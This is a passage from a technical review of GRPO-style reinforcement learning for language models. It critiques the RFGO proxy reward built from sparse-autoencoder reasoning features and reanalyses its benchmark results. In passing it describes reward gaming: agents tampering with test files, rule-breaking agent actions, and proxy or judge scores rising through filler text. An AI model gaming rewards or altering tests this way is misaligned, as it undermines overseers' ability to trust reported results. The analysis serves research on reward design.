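The remedies so far replace a group whose rewards are identical with one whose rewards differ. Another remedy keeps the original group and compares its rewards with a baseline from outside it. If the baseline doesn't depend on the rollouts being scored, it doesn't change the average direction of the update over many groups, and a poor choice only makes individual updates noisier.

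In BV-Blend, Chang and colleagues take it from the record on similar prompts. A separate, frozen network turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar lists form a cluster. For each cluster, training keeps a running mean μ_h and variance v_h of past rewards. These mix with the group's own mean m and variance s_g²:

$$b = w\,\mu_h + (1-w)\,m, \qquad s^2 = w\,v_h + (1-w)\,s_g^2$$

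The weight w ranges from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 when the cluster has a long record and its rewards vary little, and it is 0 when the cluster has not yet appeared in training.

Suppose the record has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, as in the group with two correct answers out of eight, and w is 0.5. For an all-wrong group, b is 0.125 and s is √0.09375 = 0.306, so every rollout gets an advantage of −0.41. For an all-correct group, b is 0.625 and every rollout gets +1.22. Since b stays between 0 and 1, a wrong rollout never gets a positive advantage and a correct one never gets a negative advantage.

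Chang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model that averaged 51.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for their own GRPO run. On three general benchmarks it averaged 64.1, compared with 57.3. These gains are large for a method that adds hardly any computation, and somewhat surprising, because similar wording or topic is only a rough indicator of a problem's difficulty. Koyluoglu found that counting a model's correct answers separated prompts by reward spread much better than clustering them by topic and difficulty. If a very hard problem falls in an easy cluster, each failed attempt at it gets a strongly negative advantage, however promising the attempt was.

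A critic can do better in principle, because its prediction depends on the particular prompt and the answer so far. GRPO dropped the critic to save memory, but critics have returned for training agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) sample only one rollout per prompt in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. GRPO could learn nothing from a group of one, since the mean would always equal the reward. With a critic, the rollout's reward is compared with the critic's prediction instead.

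To make this work, the critic gets two updates for every update of the model, so its predictions keep up, and its attention layers stay frozen because they were the main source of instability. The critic also needs extensive training before the reinforcement learning starts. When the model calls a tool, the calculation skips from the last token before the tool's reply to the first token after it, so the critic doesn't have to predict text that the model did not write.

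On the 2025 AIME, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 97.3 per cent when trained with a critic, against 93.5 for GRPO with the same rule for discarding outdated tokens. On SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, the scores were 29.8 and 27.0. The critic may not explain the whole difference, because the mathematics runs also differed in the variety of problems. Both methods used 128 rollouts per step, but the critic method drew them from 128 problems and GRPO from 16, and variety alone might help. Another variant also sampled one rollout per prompt, but replaced the critic with a baseline equal to the mean of the last eight rewards on that prompt. It did reasonably well but stayed far behind the critic method, which suggests that a record of past rewards can't fully replace a critic.

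Z.ai used this method in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, though not mainly because of uniform groups. Hou and colleagues wanted to avoid waiting for the slowest rollout in each group while the model that had sampled the others went out of date. Another reason, according to the article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, was that rollouts on the model's tasks ran so long that the team cut them into pieces, which made it hard to compare each rollout with the average.

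Using a critic also slightly reduces the verifier's influence on the training signal. The advantage at a token mixes the final result with the critic's predictions at later tokens. In the formula that Hou and colleagues use, the result gets only about half of the weight at the start of a rollout and nearly all of it at the end. If the prediction rises sharply after a rollout has listed the primes correctly, those early tokens can get a positive advantage even though the rollout ends in 58. This is often desirable. How well it works depends on the critic's accuracy, but the critic keeps learning from the verifier's results throughout training.

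### Changing the size of the update

RL-ZVP, the method of Le and colleagues, needs neither a record nor a second network. In a mixed group it is identical to GRPO. In a uniform group, the verifier's result fixes the sign and the model's uncertainty fixes the size:

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} +\alpha\, H_{i,t} & \text{if every rollout is correct} \\ -\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}\big) & \text{if every rollout is wrong} \end{cases}$$

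α is a positive constant, and H_{i,t} is the entropy at token t of rollout i, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The entropy is close to 0 when one token is nearly certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. The maximum is over all tokens in the same rollout.

If the highest entropy in a rollout is 1.2, a token chosen between two equally likely candidates gets +0.69α in an all-correct group and −0.51α in an all-wrong one. A token that was almost certain gets about 0 and −1.2α, respectively. Le and colleagues reason that high-entropy tokens, such as connecting words and branching points, often start a line of reasoning, so training should reinforce them most in successful rollouts and penalize them least in failed ones, which lets the model try them again.

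The second half of that argument is weaker. In an all-wrong group, the formula gives the heaviest penalties to whatever the model was most sure of. That may be a mistake, but it may equally be the second half of a word or a number copied correctly from the problem, and the formula can't distinguish between them. As Ding objects, an all-wrong group also still gives the model nothing to move towards.

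Average accuracy over the six benchmarks still rose by 2.8 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 5.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model reached 55.1 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent for dynamic sampling, which used several times as many rollouts. Between 30 and 99 per cent of the prompts in a batch gave uniform groups in these runs, so there was plenty of signal to recover. Part of the gain probably comes from the signs alone, which were enough for a large improvement in the GSM8K runs of Nie and colleagues.

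### Checking more than the final answer

All of these methods leave the verifier with one bit per rollout. Another option is to also check the actions taken along the way. This can be quite easy for agents, because a program can recognise many bad actions even when it can't tell whether the task is going well. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the reward for the final outcome and subtracts a penalty when an agent breaks a rule, for example by deleting files or repeating a request that someone has just refused. It also adds a credit when the agent fulfils a requirement. The penalty and the credit apply to the tokens of the action concerned.

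Their argument starts from the variance. If the total reward is the outcome O plus β times a score Φ for the path, then within a group

$$\text{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

In a uniform group, the first and last terms are zero, so any signal must come from differences in the path. If eight agents fail to fix a bug and two of them tamper with the test file, the other six get a higher advantage. Such differences are common early in training. Credits for progress are less dependable, because all eight agents may make no progress on a hard task.

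On TerminalBench, where agents work with real shell commands, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with penalties committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained on outcomes alone. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it had not reduced violations simply by ceasing to act. The task success rates were 9.7 and 12.2 per cent, which Li and Shi describe as equal, but they differed so much between seeds that the test would have missed a moderate loss. On their simpler tasks, success stayed high.

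When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward, with only penalties left, success fell to zero on every seed because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. In an all-wrong group, the outcome reward likewise contributes nothing to that update, so only the penalties count. Li and Shi address this by pairing each penalty with a credit, showing the model a few examples of good conduct at the start, and fading out the penalties once the agent complies. Even then, the agent learns from an all-wrong group how to fail without breaking the rules, which is valuable for a deployed agent but does not bring it much closer to solving the task.

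Mathematics has no comparable list of forbidden moves. In *Spectral Policy Optimization*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore use a stronger language model to find the first mistake in each wrong answer. This model reads the answer sentence by sentence alongside a reference solution, and the score is the share of the text before the first clear error. If the fourth of five equal steps is wrong, the score is 3/5. An S-shaped function turns the score into a reward that is always below 1, the reward for a correct answer, and GRPO then proceeds as usual. They report better performance than GRPO for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Groups with only correct answers still provide no signal, which they consider reasonable.

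Using a judge to score wrong rollouts begins to replace the verifier's check with an opinion. Suppose the judge gives two of eight wrong rollouts a score of 3/5 and the other six 1/5. After standardising, the two get +1.73 and the six get −0.58, the same values they would get if the two had been correct. The verifier rejected all eight, yet training now makes two of them more likely. Chen and colleagues note that a correct answer still earns the highest reward, so the best possible model is the same as before. That is true, but it helps little on problems where the model never finds a correct answer, because the judge's scores are then its only training signal.

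The judge's score also has weaknesses that a final answer does not. Chen and colleagues observed that even strong judges reach different verdicts when the instructions change, so they give the judge a reference solution. The score can also rise without better reasoning, because it is the share of the text that is sound. An answer with three sound sentences out of five scores 0.6, but if it first restates the problem in five more true sentences, it scores 0.8. Still, a judge with a reference solution can compare the answer with something external, while RFGO's proxy reward uses neither a judge nor a reference solution and relies on the features of the model being trained.

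The table sets out what each remedy does with a uniform group. "Group rewards" means that the size comes from the ordinary GRPO formula.

| Remedy | Who sets the direction | Who sets the size | All-wrong groups | All-correct groups | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO's dynamic sampling | Verifier | Group rewards | Discarded | Discarded | About twice the rollouts or more |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | Verifier | Group rewards | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided | Eight rollouts per prompt, once |
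| LEEPS | Verifier | Group rewards | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided | About two seconds per step |
| SAGE | Verifier | Group rewards | Served | Not served | One more group per hint level |
| LSPO | Verifier | Group rewards and probability ratio | About 43% served | Not served | Adapter training and a second group |
| Backward rewriting | Verifier | Group rewards | Served through a new problem | Not served | Rewriting the problems |
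| BV-Blend | Verifier | Group rewards and past rewards | Served | Served | Very little |
| Critic | Verifier, partly the critic | Critic's predictions | Served | Served | A second network |
| RL-ZVP | Verifier | Token entropy | Served | Served | Very little |
| RLVP | Verifier and rule checks | Penalties and credits | Served if the paths differ | Served if the paths differ | Running the rules |
| AI judging | Judge, in all-wrong groups | Judge's score | Served | Not served | A stronger model reads every wrong answer |

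## A proxy reward built from reasoning features, and its test results

RFGO ranks the rollouts in a uniform group by the weighted activity of reasoning features, averaged over each rollout. It takes the sign of each advantage from these features, whereas BV-Blend and RL-ZVP, which also keep uniform groups, take it from the verifier.

### The temporal sparse autoencoder

The RFGO experiments use Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The SAE reads the activations at layer 16 and has 24,576 features. It was trained on a copy of the model that had already gone through 58 steps of ordinary GRPO, about one pass through the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The SAE was then frozen, so the same activations always produce the same features, even as the model changes. But RFGO can't start until a GRPO run has finished, and its SAE has to interpret activations from a different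 model than the one it was trained on.

The SAE is of the temporal kind that Bhalla and colleagues developed. Its steady, high-level features made up a fifth of the total in their main experiments. These have to rebuild the activations as well as they can on their own. The full set then has to rebuild them too, so the remaining, low-level features pick up whatever the others missed. In the form that RFGO uses, the training term that keeps the high-level features steady is

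$$L_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(u_t^{(i)},\,u_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(u_t^{(i)},\,u_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

Here u_t^(i) is the vector of high-level features at token t of passage i, N is the number of passages in the batch, and s is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The fraction is large when a token's features resemble those of the token before it and differ from those in other passages.

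In a batch of two passages, if neighbouring tokens have a similarity of 0.9 and tokens from different passages have a similarity of 0.1, the fraction is 0.69 and the penalty is 0.37. If the features were constant everywhere, both similarities would be 1, the fraction would be 0.5 and the penalty would rise to 0.69. The SAE therefore can't reduce the penalty by making its features steady but meaningless.

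On Gemma 2 2B, this worked roughly as intended. The high-level features scored 0.10 on a measure of abrupt change, against 0.15 for a comparable SAE without the extra term, and both SAEs explained 75 per cent of the variance in the activations. Simple classifiers using the features were also better at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from. The tests covered topic, context and grammar, but not whether an argument was valid.

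Steady features suit a score averaged over a whole rollout, because the score then depends less on single words. But all the rollouts in a group answer the same question, so features that follow topic and context should have similar values in each, and the scores will probably be close together. Another drawback is that a feature's activity at a token can partly reflect something the model wrote much earlier. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, a few features from an earlier text kept firing in a later one.

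The RFGO paper compares a temporal SAE with an ordinary one at the same training step. The temporal SAE had 2,875 features that activated most strongly on one of 38 common reasoning keywords, and the ordinary one had 2,837. The difference was much larger for features that peaked on punctuation and white space, with 1,178 in the temporal SAE and 1,987 in the ordinary one. The temporal SAE thus seems to have fewer features for punctuation but hardly any more for reasoning words.

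### ReasonScore

RFGO uses ReasonScore, a rule from *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), to decide which of the 24,576 features have to do with reasoning. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues compared solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems and listed the words that R1 used far more often. After dropping words that are frequent in ordinary books, they chose ten that indicate reasoning. R1's typical reasoning vocabulary includes "maybe", "but" and "wait". Each occurrence of a chosen word, along with the two tokens before it and the three after, counts as reasoning tokens.

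ReasonScore then measures how much more a feature contributes on reasoning tokens than elsewhere:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

The average activity of feature i is μ_i⁺ on reasoning tokens and μ_i⁻ on all other tokens. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each average into a share of total activity. The entropy H_i ranges from 0, when the feature is active around only one of the ten words, to 1, when it is equally active around all of them. The exponent α, which Galichin and colleagues set to 0.7, controls how strongly the formula penalises a narrow feature.

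Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4 per cent of the activity on reasoning tokens and 0.1 per cent of the activity elsewhere. If it is equally active around all ten words, its score is 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003. If it is equally active around only two of them, H is log 2/log 10 = 0.30. Raising H to the power 0.7 gives 0.43, so the score drops to 0.43 × 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.0007. If it is active only around "wait", its score is −0.001, however strongly it fires there.

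RFGO uses the same formula with its own list of reasoning-token groups. Neither version measures whether the reasoning is correct, so a feature that fires on "therefore" gets the same credit whether or not the conclusion follows. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives theoretical reasons to suspect that features selected by such contrasts concentrate on surface cues.

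Galichin and colleagues used the score only to shortlist 200 of the 65,536 features in an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. They then read the passages on which each one fired and found that only 46 showed a clear pattern of uncertainty, exploration or reflection. When they amplified these 46 one at a time, nine raised accuracy on MATH-500 by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. RFGO relies on the assumption that more activity in its reasoning features is better, but amplifying most of these hand-checked features did not help.

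Some of the features described in the RFGO paper are also closer to presentation habits than to inference steps. The paper reports 13 features whose ReasonScore started near zero and became clearly positive during ordinary GRPO training. One fires on "The final answer is" just before the boxed answer, and another on "we can write" before a new equation. A third fires on openings such as "Identify the condition", which might well go along with better solutions, since breaking a problem into parts often helps.

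### From features to a reward

With the features and their weights in place, the reward for rollout i is

$$R_i^{\text{RFGO}} = \frac{\sum_t M_{i,t}\sum_{j\in F}\omega_j\, z_{i,t,j}}{\sum_t M_{i,t}}$$

F is the set of reasoning features, z_{i,t,j} is the activity of feature j at token t, and ω_j is that feature's weight, which comes from its ReasonScore. M_{i,t} is 1 for response tokens and 0 for the rest, such as padding. The inner sum gives each token a score, and the fraction averages these scores over the response.

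Because the reward is an average over tokens, length alone doesn't raise it, but text on which the reasoning features are unusually active does. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average score of 0.50. If the model adds 20 tokens of connecting phrases that score 0.72 each, the average rises to (100 + 14.4)/220 = 0.52. If it instead writes out one more step of addition, using eight tokens on which no reasoning feature fires, the average falls to 100/208 = 0.48. The extra step may be more useful than the connecting phrases, but it lowers the reward.

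A simple switch decides when this score applies:

$$\tilde{R}_i = \begin{cases} R_i^{\text{RFGO}} & \text{if } R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_G \\ R_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

R_i is the verifier's reward and R̃_i is the reward that GRPO uses. The two never mix within a group, and a single different result turns the proxy off for all of its rollouts. This can make the treatment of a wrong answer depend on luck. In a group of eight with one success, all seven failures have an advantage of −0.38. If the eighth rollout had failed too, the failure with the highest feature score would have had a positive advantage, possibly a large one. (RFGO also uses the features in mixed groups, where they make the update somewhat larger or smaller at each token while the verifier sets its direction.)

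Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *SAEPO*. Their SAE-based signal is absent when a group's rollouts are all wrong or all correct.

### A group of four

Suppose four rollouts try to sum the primes below 20, and all fail. The first omits 2 and answers 75. The second explains at length why 1 should count as a prime and answers 78. The third lists the primes quickly, omits 19 and answers 58. The fourth gives a moderate amount of explanation and answers 78. Suppose their feature scores are 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50, in that order.

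The mean is 0.50, so the deviations are 0, +0.02, −0.02 and 0. The variance is (0.0004 + 0.0004)/4 = 0.0002 and the standard deviation is 0.0141. Dividing by it gives the advantages:

| Rollout | Feature score | Difference from mean | Advantage | Effect if all four are wrong | Effect if all four are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| 2 | 0.52 | +0.02 | +1.41 | A wrong answer becomes more likely | A correct answer becomes more likely |
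| 3 | 0.48 | −0.02 | −1.41 | A wrong answer becomes less likely | A correct answer becomes less likely |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | None | None |

In a group of four with two verified successes, the correct rollouts would get +1 and the wrong ones −1. The proxy reward therefore reinforces the long-winded argument that 1 is a prime more strongly than verification would reinforce a correct answer in that group, and it discourages the solution that only forgot 19 more strongly than verification would discourage a wrong answer.

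The last column applies the same scores to four rollouts that all end in the correct answer, 77. The advantages are the same as before because the formula for the proxy reward does not include the verifier's result, and the switch checks only that the four results are equal, not whether they are 0 or 1. A correct solution therefore becomes less likely, perhaps only because it was brief.

The same outcomes occur whenever the scores in a group are unequal, because the group's advantages add up to zero, so some must be positive and others negative. RFGO therefore reinforces at least one wrong answer in every such all-wrong group and suppresses at least one correct answer in every such all-correct group. RL-ZVP can't do either because the verifier determines the signs of its advantages.

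Reinforcing a wrong answer could bring the model closer to a solution if the favoured rollout set up the problem correctly and slipped at the end. The judge in *Spectral Policy Optimization* works on this principle, but its reference solution gives it some basis for deciding which answer came closest. Ranking the rollouts in an all-correct group is less useful because the model already solves the problem. The ranking can only teach a preference among correct solutions, in this case for text on which the reasoning features are more active.

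### Dividing by a small standard deviation

A difference of 0.02 in the feature score has a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, here 0.0141, which multiplies every deviation by about 71. In the group with two verified successes, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it only doubles the deviations. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the two rollouts would get advantages of +0.02 and −0.02, while those in the verified group would get +0.5 and −0.5. The proxy's advantages would then be one twenty-fifth the size of the verifier's instead of 41 per cent larger.

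After the division, the squares of the advantages in a group always add up to G, however close together the scores were. If seven rollouts in a group of eight had identical feature scores and the eighth scored very slightly higher, its advantage would be +2.65, the same as a single verified success would receive in a group of that size.

With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can't do much damage. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that in groups of eight it stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant, because the largest possible standard deviation is 0.5 and the smallest above zero is 0.331. This bound doesn't hold for fractional rewards. Li and colleagues train models to recommend films and similar items, and one reward they consider is the share of people in an online discussion who named a title. If 40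 people replied, a title that only one person named can earn the same advantage as a title that all 40 named, though its reward is one-fortieth as large. Feature scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so even this forty-fold limit doesn't apply to them.

They call this a worst case, not a typical outcome, and their experiments support this. One model trained on the averaged reward diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another, trained with an additional control on the length of its lists, performed as well as with 0/1 rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation even improved its results.

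Other experiments favored leaving out the division by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that the division gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 about the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. In its test with finely graded rewards, the model improved faster and reached a higher peak reward without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that the division helps when differences in reward are reliable, but hurts when the rewards are noisy and close together, because it also enlarges the noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reasoning collapse in agents, supports this with a proof that the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The variance is 0.0002 in the worked example and 0.25 in the verified group, so with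 everything else equal, this minimum would be 1,250 times higher for the proxy.

The proxy reward therefore helps only if a small difference in the feature score reliably indicates better reasoning. The RFGO paper reports neither the typical spread of scores within a group nor how well the scores track reasoning quality. Features that follow the topic make a narrow spread likely, and noise does the most harm when the spread is narrow.

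Leaving out the division would make the push smaller, but if most groups in a batch are uniform, this would help less than the factor of 25 suggests. Common optimisers such as Adam scale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a batch of mostly weak signals can still move the weights about as far as a batch of strong ones. The signs would stay the same, so the argument that 1 is prime would still become more likely, only more slowly.

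### A safeguard that leaves the proxy unchecked

The RFGO paper warns that feature activity "may reward reasoning-like text if used without verifier grounding". RFGO therefore keeps the verifier's rewards wherever they are informative and uses the feature score as a reward only in zero-variance groups.

The safeguard limits how often the proxy is used, but it also restricts that use to groups where the verifier can't correct the proxy's ranking. A wrong answer full of confident connectives would rank below a correct one in a mixed group, but in an all-wrong group it may rank first because of those connectives.

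The verifier still has some influence through mixed groups in the same batch, which update the same weights. If the proxy encouraged a style that led to wrong answers, the verifier would penalise that style wherever it made a rollout fail in a group where another passed. The KL penalty, set to β = 0.001 in these runs, also slightly limits how far the model drifts from the reference model. If only a tenth of the groups are uniform, these two constraints might well be enough to counteract such a style.

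They are weaker on hard problems, because more of the groups are uniform. If training on the proxy lowered the model's success rate from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of groups of eight that are uniform would rise from 43 to 66 per cent. A harmful proxy would therefore supply a growing share of the training signal as the model got worse. A helpful proxy's share would shrink at first, as successes appeared and the verifier supplied more of the signal, then grow again once the model was so good at a problem that all eight rollouts passed.

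The best argument for RFGO is that its score only has to favour sounder reasoning somewhat more often than not, since errors in individual groups tend to cancel out over thousands of groups. An all-wrong group would otherwise contribute only the KL penalty, so even a weak signal could be useful.

However, that argument holds only if, among wrong answers to the same problem, those with higher feature scores are better attempts on average. A correlation between feature activity and accuracy across all answers would not be enough. A confused model may well write "wait" and "maybe" more often than one that makes a single mistake in an otherwise direct solution. ReasonScore gives the most weight to features that are active around such words, so it could favour the more confused attempts among those that fail.

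When the researchers trained the model on single hard problems, one of the features whose ReasonScore rose most was active on words such as "Therefore", "so" and "they". They describe these words as common in long explanations "regardless of whether the reasoning is valid", and conclude that such training tends to reinforce filler. The weights in the proxy reward also come from ReasonScore, so a feature for filler can get a high weight unless someone inspects the features and removes it.

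### The reported scores

RFGO's researchers report that it averaged 38.40 per cent across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.67 for ordinary GRPO on the full training set. GRPO averaged 30.91 when trained only on the hard problems, which the model had failed in all eight attempts before training. Rewriting the hard problems backwards gave 36.86. The researchers conclude that guidance from reasoning features makes better use of difficult problems.

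The same paper also has a larger comparison of training sets of different difficulty, which uses the same model and benchmarks but no proxy reward. The first four rows below come from the comparison with RFGO and the last four from the comparison of difficulty levels. A problem is medium if one to seven of its eight attempts passed.

| Training | AMC | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
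|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 40.96 | 72.20 | 10.00 | 25.37 | 34.82 | 36.67 |
| Hard problems | 39.76 | 65.00 | 3.33 | 15.81 | 30.65 | 30.91 |
| Hard problems, rewritten | 43.37 | 68.40 | 13.33 | 26.47 | 32.74 | 36.86 |
| RFGO | 44.56 | 72.00 | 16.67 | 25.00 | 33.78 | 38.40 |
| None (untrained model) | 39.76 | 65.00 | 3.33 | 15.81 | 30.65 | 30.91 |
| Full data | 50.76 | 70.00 | 10.00 | 23.90 | 33.48 | 37.63 |
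| Hard problems | 43.37 | 64.00 | 3.33 | 16.54 | 32.14 | 31.88 |
| Medium problems | 46.99 | 71.00 | 13.33 | 25.00 | 34.08 | 38.08 |

In the RFGO comparison, the row for training on hard problems is identical to the row for the untrained model on all five benchmarks. The other comparison has different figures for training on hard problems, so this is almost certainly a copying mistake. Using those figures, which appear to be correct, reduces RFGO's lead over training on hard problems only slightly, from 7.5 points to 6.5.

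The two rows for full data matter more, because they differ by almost ten points on AMC, a set of competition problems. They may come from separate runs of the same recipe, in which case they show how much scores can vary between runs. RFGO's lead falls from 1.73 points over the first row to 0.77 over the second, which also has a higher AMC score than RFGO. That score, 50.76, may also be wrong, because nearly every AMC score in the paper corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 83, and the closest such value is 50.60. RFGO's 44.56 is probably a misprint for 44.58.

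Ordinary GRPO trained on medium problems averaged 38.08 across the five benchmarks, 0.32 points behind RFGO. The AIME has 30 problems, so one answer changes the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. RFGO's advantage over choosing better training problems is therefore smaller than the effect of one AIME answer.

RFGO's lead over the model trained on full data also comes from a few problems. RFGO solved five of the 30 AIME problems, and the full-data model solved three. That difference adds 1.33 points to RFGO's lead, and solving three more AMC problems adds 0.72. RFGO did slightly worse on the other three benchmarks, which reduces its lead to 1.73 points.

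Because the average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500, it helps to count the solved problems directly. The percentages fit test sets of 83, 500, 30, 272 and 672 problems, or 1,557 in total:

| Training | Average score | Problems solved out of 1,557 |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, RFGO comparison | 36.67 | 701 |
| Full data, difficulty comparison | 37.63 | 685 |
| Medium problems | 38.08 | 695 |
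| RFGO | 38.40 | 697 |
| Hard problems, difficulty comparison | 31.88 | 618 |

On this count, RFGO falls between the two full-data results and solves four fewer problems than the one its researchers compare it with. Weighting each benchmark equally is common and defensible, since the two largest sets would otherwise dominate. But a real, sizable improvement should appear under both ways of counting, and this one appears only when the benchmarks are weighted equally.

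Training on a single problem can match these results. In the one-problem experiments, the run that started with an average reward of 0.43 produced a model that averages 39.84 over the same five benchmarks, more than RFGO. That run was the best of 30, so training on a typical problem would produce a lower score. Still, this model can reach a score around 38 or 40 with very little data and no feature-based reward.

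RFGO compares most favourably with GRPO trained on hard problems. The researchers don't label RFGO's training set in their table, but they credit the method with making use of difficult samples without rewriting them, which suggests that they trained it on the hard problems. If so, RFGO solved 79 more test problems than ordinary GRPO did after training on the same problems. This gap is much larger than those between the other runs, and it would mean that RFGO made hard problems about as useful for training as medium ones.

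Still, the result can't show that the proxy reward caused the gain, because RFGO combines the proxy with the token weighting in mixed groups, and the researchers tested only the combination. The proxy is the more likely cause early in training, when hard problems produce few mixed groups for the weighting to act on. Once the model begins to solve some of these problems, either part could explain the gain. Separating their effects would require at least one run with only the token weighting and another with only the proxy.

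The researchers call their interventions "lightweight validations of the proposed mechanism" and say they were not searching for the best possible algorithm, so a narrow lead shouldn't count against them, and a single small model is a reasonable place to start. But controls matter even more here than in a comparison of algorithms, because the purpose of testing a mechanism is to find out why something works. The most informative control would give random scores to the rollouts in uniform groups. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that models such as Qwen2.5 improve considerably even with spurious rewards, and RFGO's test model belongs to that family. If random scores also raised the average to about 38, the reasoning features would have contributed little to the result.

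## Whether reasoning features respond to valid reasoning

The feature score can beat random scores in a uniform group only if the features are more active on valid reasoning than on invalid reasoning about the same problem. Reasoning is valid when every step follows from the problem or from earlier steps, whether or not the final answer matches the answer key. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing the steps separately from the answer, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut.

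### Detecting reasoning and detecting correct reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. The feature must fire reliably on text that contains reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on text that only uses phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider". It must also still fire when the same argument is reworded.

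In the primes problem, such a feature would fire on "2 has no divisors except 1 and itself, so it belongs on the list" and on a terser version of that step. It would not fire on "Therefore, let us consider where to have lunch". The three conditions don't concern correctness, so it could also fire on the flawed step "1 has no divisors except 1 and itself, so it belongs on the list". A feature can serve as a proxy for validity only if it is also more active on sound steps than on flawed ones.

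Models represent the kind of reasoning they are carrying out. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, divided solutions into eight kinds of operation, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction and doing arithmetic. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell these operations apart. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a passage of the right kind scores higher than one of another kind. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

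On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probes reached 0.94, against 0.85 for a classifier that saw only the words. They still reached 0.92 on passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation, so they were not relying only on keywords. But they worked almost as well on passages with errors (0.955) as on those without (0.971). The activations therefore show that a model is making a deduction about as clearly when the deduction is wrong as when it is right.

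Even a probe with perfect accuracy may not be detecting reasoning. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning without error. But each kind of reasoning came from a different data set with its own format, and accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effect of format.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether models detect invalid reasoning that accompanies a correct answer. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and kept the answer but spoiled the reasoning, by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential one, removing a premise from the question or replacing the argument with circular assertions. One spoiled solution invokes an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to justify its answer of 20 trucks, and GPT 6 Astra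 gave it full marks. The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4 per cent of the spoiled solutions and GPT 5 detected 51.6 per cent, although every model solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. The standard is strict, because readers often fill in a missing step themselves, and human graders were close to chance on solutions with a step missing.

The same researchers trained probes on open models to detect valid reasoning. A probe was right about 89 per cent of the time when the answer and the reasoning were both good or both bad, but less than 50 per cent when a right answer followed flawed reasoning. Replacing the activations at the final answer with those of a wrong answer also flipped many of the models' verdicts. The representation the probes found seems to have largely encoded whether the answer was correct rather than whether the reasoning was valid.

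Every answer in an all-correct group is right, so only the reasoning can differ. RFGO's features would have to distinguish sound from flawed reasoning in such cases, where a probe trained to do this performed worse than chance.

### What happens when the features are amplified

Galichin and colleagues provide the main evidence that features selected using reasoning words matter for reasoning. ReasonScore selects features by their activity around ten words, so a feature could score highly because it represents doubt or because it prepares the model to write "maybe". To find out what the features do, the researchers steered the model by adding a feature's pattern to its activations while it wrote, at twice the highest strength they had seen in reasoning text.

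They did this with the nine features that had helped most in a first round on MATH-500, and with one that had shortened the answers. The table shows the seven features with published results. The scores are percentages based on a majority vote over four answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per answer, MATH-500 |
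|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 3,900 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 3,400 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 4,100 |
| 16441 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 4,100 |
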